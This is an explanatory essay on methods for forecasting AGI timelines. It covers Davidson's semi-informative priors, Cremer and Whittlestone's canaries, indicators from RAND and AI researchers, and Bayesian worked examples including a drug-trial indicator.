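After 64 years without success, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%. So the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

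Davidson rejects this answer, because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious projects hardly ever go that quickly. His version replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, f:

chance of success next year = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

Here n is the number of failed years, and v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets v to 1. If f is 1/300, then 64 failed years lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Decades of failure are therefore a weak argument against AGI for anyone who already expected it to be hard.

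The value of f comes from four reference classes:

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading |
| Ambitious technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

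Davidson considers the first class the most relevant. It is based on 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years, but these were all successes, so he lowered his conservative estimate to account for failed projects. He considers the conjectures the least relevant, although they have the best data.

Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in research work or in computing instead of by years, which raised the estimate from 4% to 8% and 15% respectively. After combining the versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1–18%.

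Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) warns that the choice of reference classes has a very large effect on the conclusions. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, makes a related complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, so that readers cannot rely on the introduction. Davidson published a tool that helps by letting readers enter their own assumptions, though it offers no guidance on which to choose.

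A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* went further and called the method useless, because AGI research had no clear-cut first trial to assign a sensible probability to. That objection is less damaging than it sounds, because people can debate what the probability implies without believing in a first trial. When v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that AGI has an even chance of arriving within 299 years of work.

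A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone might give heads a 50% chance both for a coin they have tested thousands of times and for one they have never seen. Davidson's range of 1–18% conveys some of this uncertainty, but people tend to quote only the 8%.

The most serious limitation is that Davidson's method deliberately leaves out everything AI systems have achieved, including every milestone. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6% when he added the assumption that AGI would not arrive by 2025. That assumption proved correct, so the method's forecast fell while AI went from writing passable paragraphs to performing at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

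Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to which people would add other evidence. Under Bayes' rule, for example, a milestone with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise 8% to 11.5%, and one with a ratio of 10 would raise it to 47%. He also wrote that the method is less useful when a project has clear precursors, and gave the example of a large civilisation on Mars, which people would see coming long in advance. People who propose sets of indicators are trying to find out whether AGI has such precursors.

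### Canaries

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to find early warning signs, or "canaries," of a major event. Experts list the milestones on the way to the event, then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those on the only route to something important.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone took the limitations of AI that 25 experts had named in earlier interviews and drew the map themselves. Their event was AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They found three candidates:

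- representing a situation as separate parts that the system can recombine, which they thought underpinned grammar and mathematical reasoning
- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it already knows
- reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

If a canary really is necessary for an event, its absence rules out the event, but its arrival may be much weaker evidence. A necessary milestone has a probability of 1 if the event is near, so its likelihood ratio is 1 divided by its probability if the event is not near. If that second probability is 0.6, the ratio is only about 1.7. Electricity, for example, is necessary for AGI, but people don't treat its availability as a sign that AGI is near.

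Language models already write grammatical text and prove theorems, which the map shows as depending on the first candidate ability. Either the models acquired that ability without anyone announcing it, or they did not need it. The map can't be used to tell which, because it includes no test for when a canary has arrived.

Cremer and Whittlestone preferred false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggested a low threshold for calling something a canary. That is reasonable for their main purpose of deciding what the public should discuss, but it lowers the likelihood ratio and makes canaries less useful for forecasting. They also worried that identifying the capabilities AI lacks could help developers build them.

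### Indicators from RAND and from AI researchers

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, effects on the economy, spending on computing, and abilities that matter for national security. They prefer to combine several imperfect signals, and warn against "trip wires" that trigger an automatic response, because AI has passed many striking thresholds and none has changed policy much by itself. But they suggest some points at which planners should reconsider, such as when AI automates more than half of AI research.

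One of the report's indicators became outdated very quickly. The report's table lists ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles, as a test on which leading models still scored well below experts, but elsewhere the report gives a score of roughly 85% for a Google model in February 2026.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked which milestones would show that AI was speeding up AI research. Coding ability came up eight times and one-off demonstrations of independent research five times. Three participants suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI. The team invited 182 people and found many of the participants through personal contacts, so the sample was not random.

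In one of the more specific answers, a professor proposed 10,000 lines of code with no errors as a milestone, because a model that could write them could rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines of computer-checked code, so AI has met a literal version of this milestone without rewriting PyTorch. Another participant, discussing regulatory limits, had made the general point that the more concrete a threshold is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from what people care about.

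The next table uses Bayes' rule to estimate how far indicators from all three sources would move a starting forecast of 10% for general capability within ten years. None of the sources gives the probabilities needed, so the ones in the table are rough guesses for illustration.

| Indicator | Proposed by | Probability if general capability is near | If it is not | A 10% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
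| Spending on computing keeps rising | Sarma and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.8 | 12% |
| High scores on unfamiliar reasoning puzzles | Sarma and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Flexible memory | Cremer and Whittlestone | 1 | 0.5 | 18% |
| An AI system trains a small language model almost unaided | Field and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.3 | 23% |
| AI judges research ideas well in a field it was not trained on | Field and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |

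Sarma and colleagues rate the trend in computing as a highly robust signal, meaning that it is consistent and independent, not that it predicts a date. Companies would probably keep spending for a while even if general capability were decades away, so this reliable signal moves the forecast very little.

The ability to judge research ideas should move a forecast most, because it is hard to reach by practising for a test that a computer can score. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder. The TASTE study suggests that this milestone was still some way off in August 2026.

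### An indicator for medicine

None of the three sets includes a drug development milestone. One researcher in the interview study, a PhD student, expected such milestones to come more slowly but to mean more.

Results from phase 2 trials would be a good indicator. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI has doubled the usual phase 2 success rate from 33% to 66%, and a 90% chance that it has changed nothing. If seven of the next ten AI-discovered drugs pass, that result is 17 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the usual one, and the forecast rises to 65%. If four of ten pass, as in Jayatunga's count, the forecast falls to about 3%. A smaller improvement would be much harder to detect. The comparison is also fair only if the drugs have targets as difficult as usual.

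The FDA's decision on zasocitinib should move this forecast much less, even though it will be much bigger news. The phase 3 results are already public and strong, so approval is likely whether or not AI has made drug development more successful.
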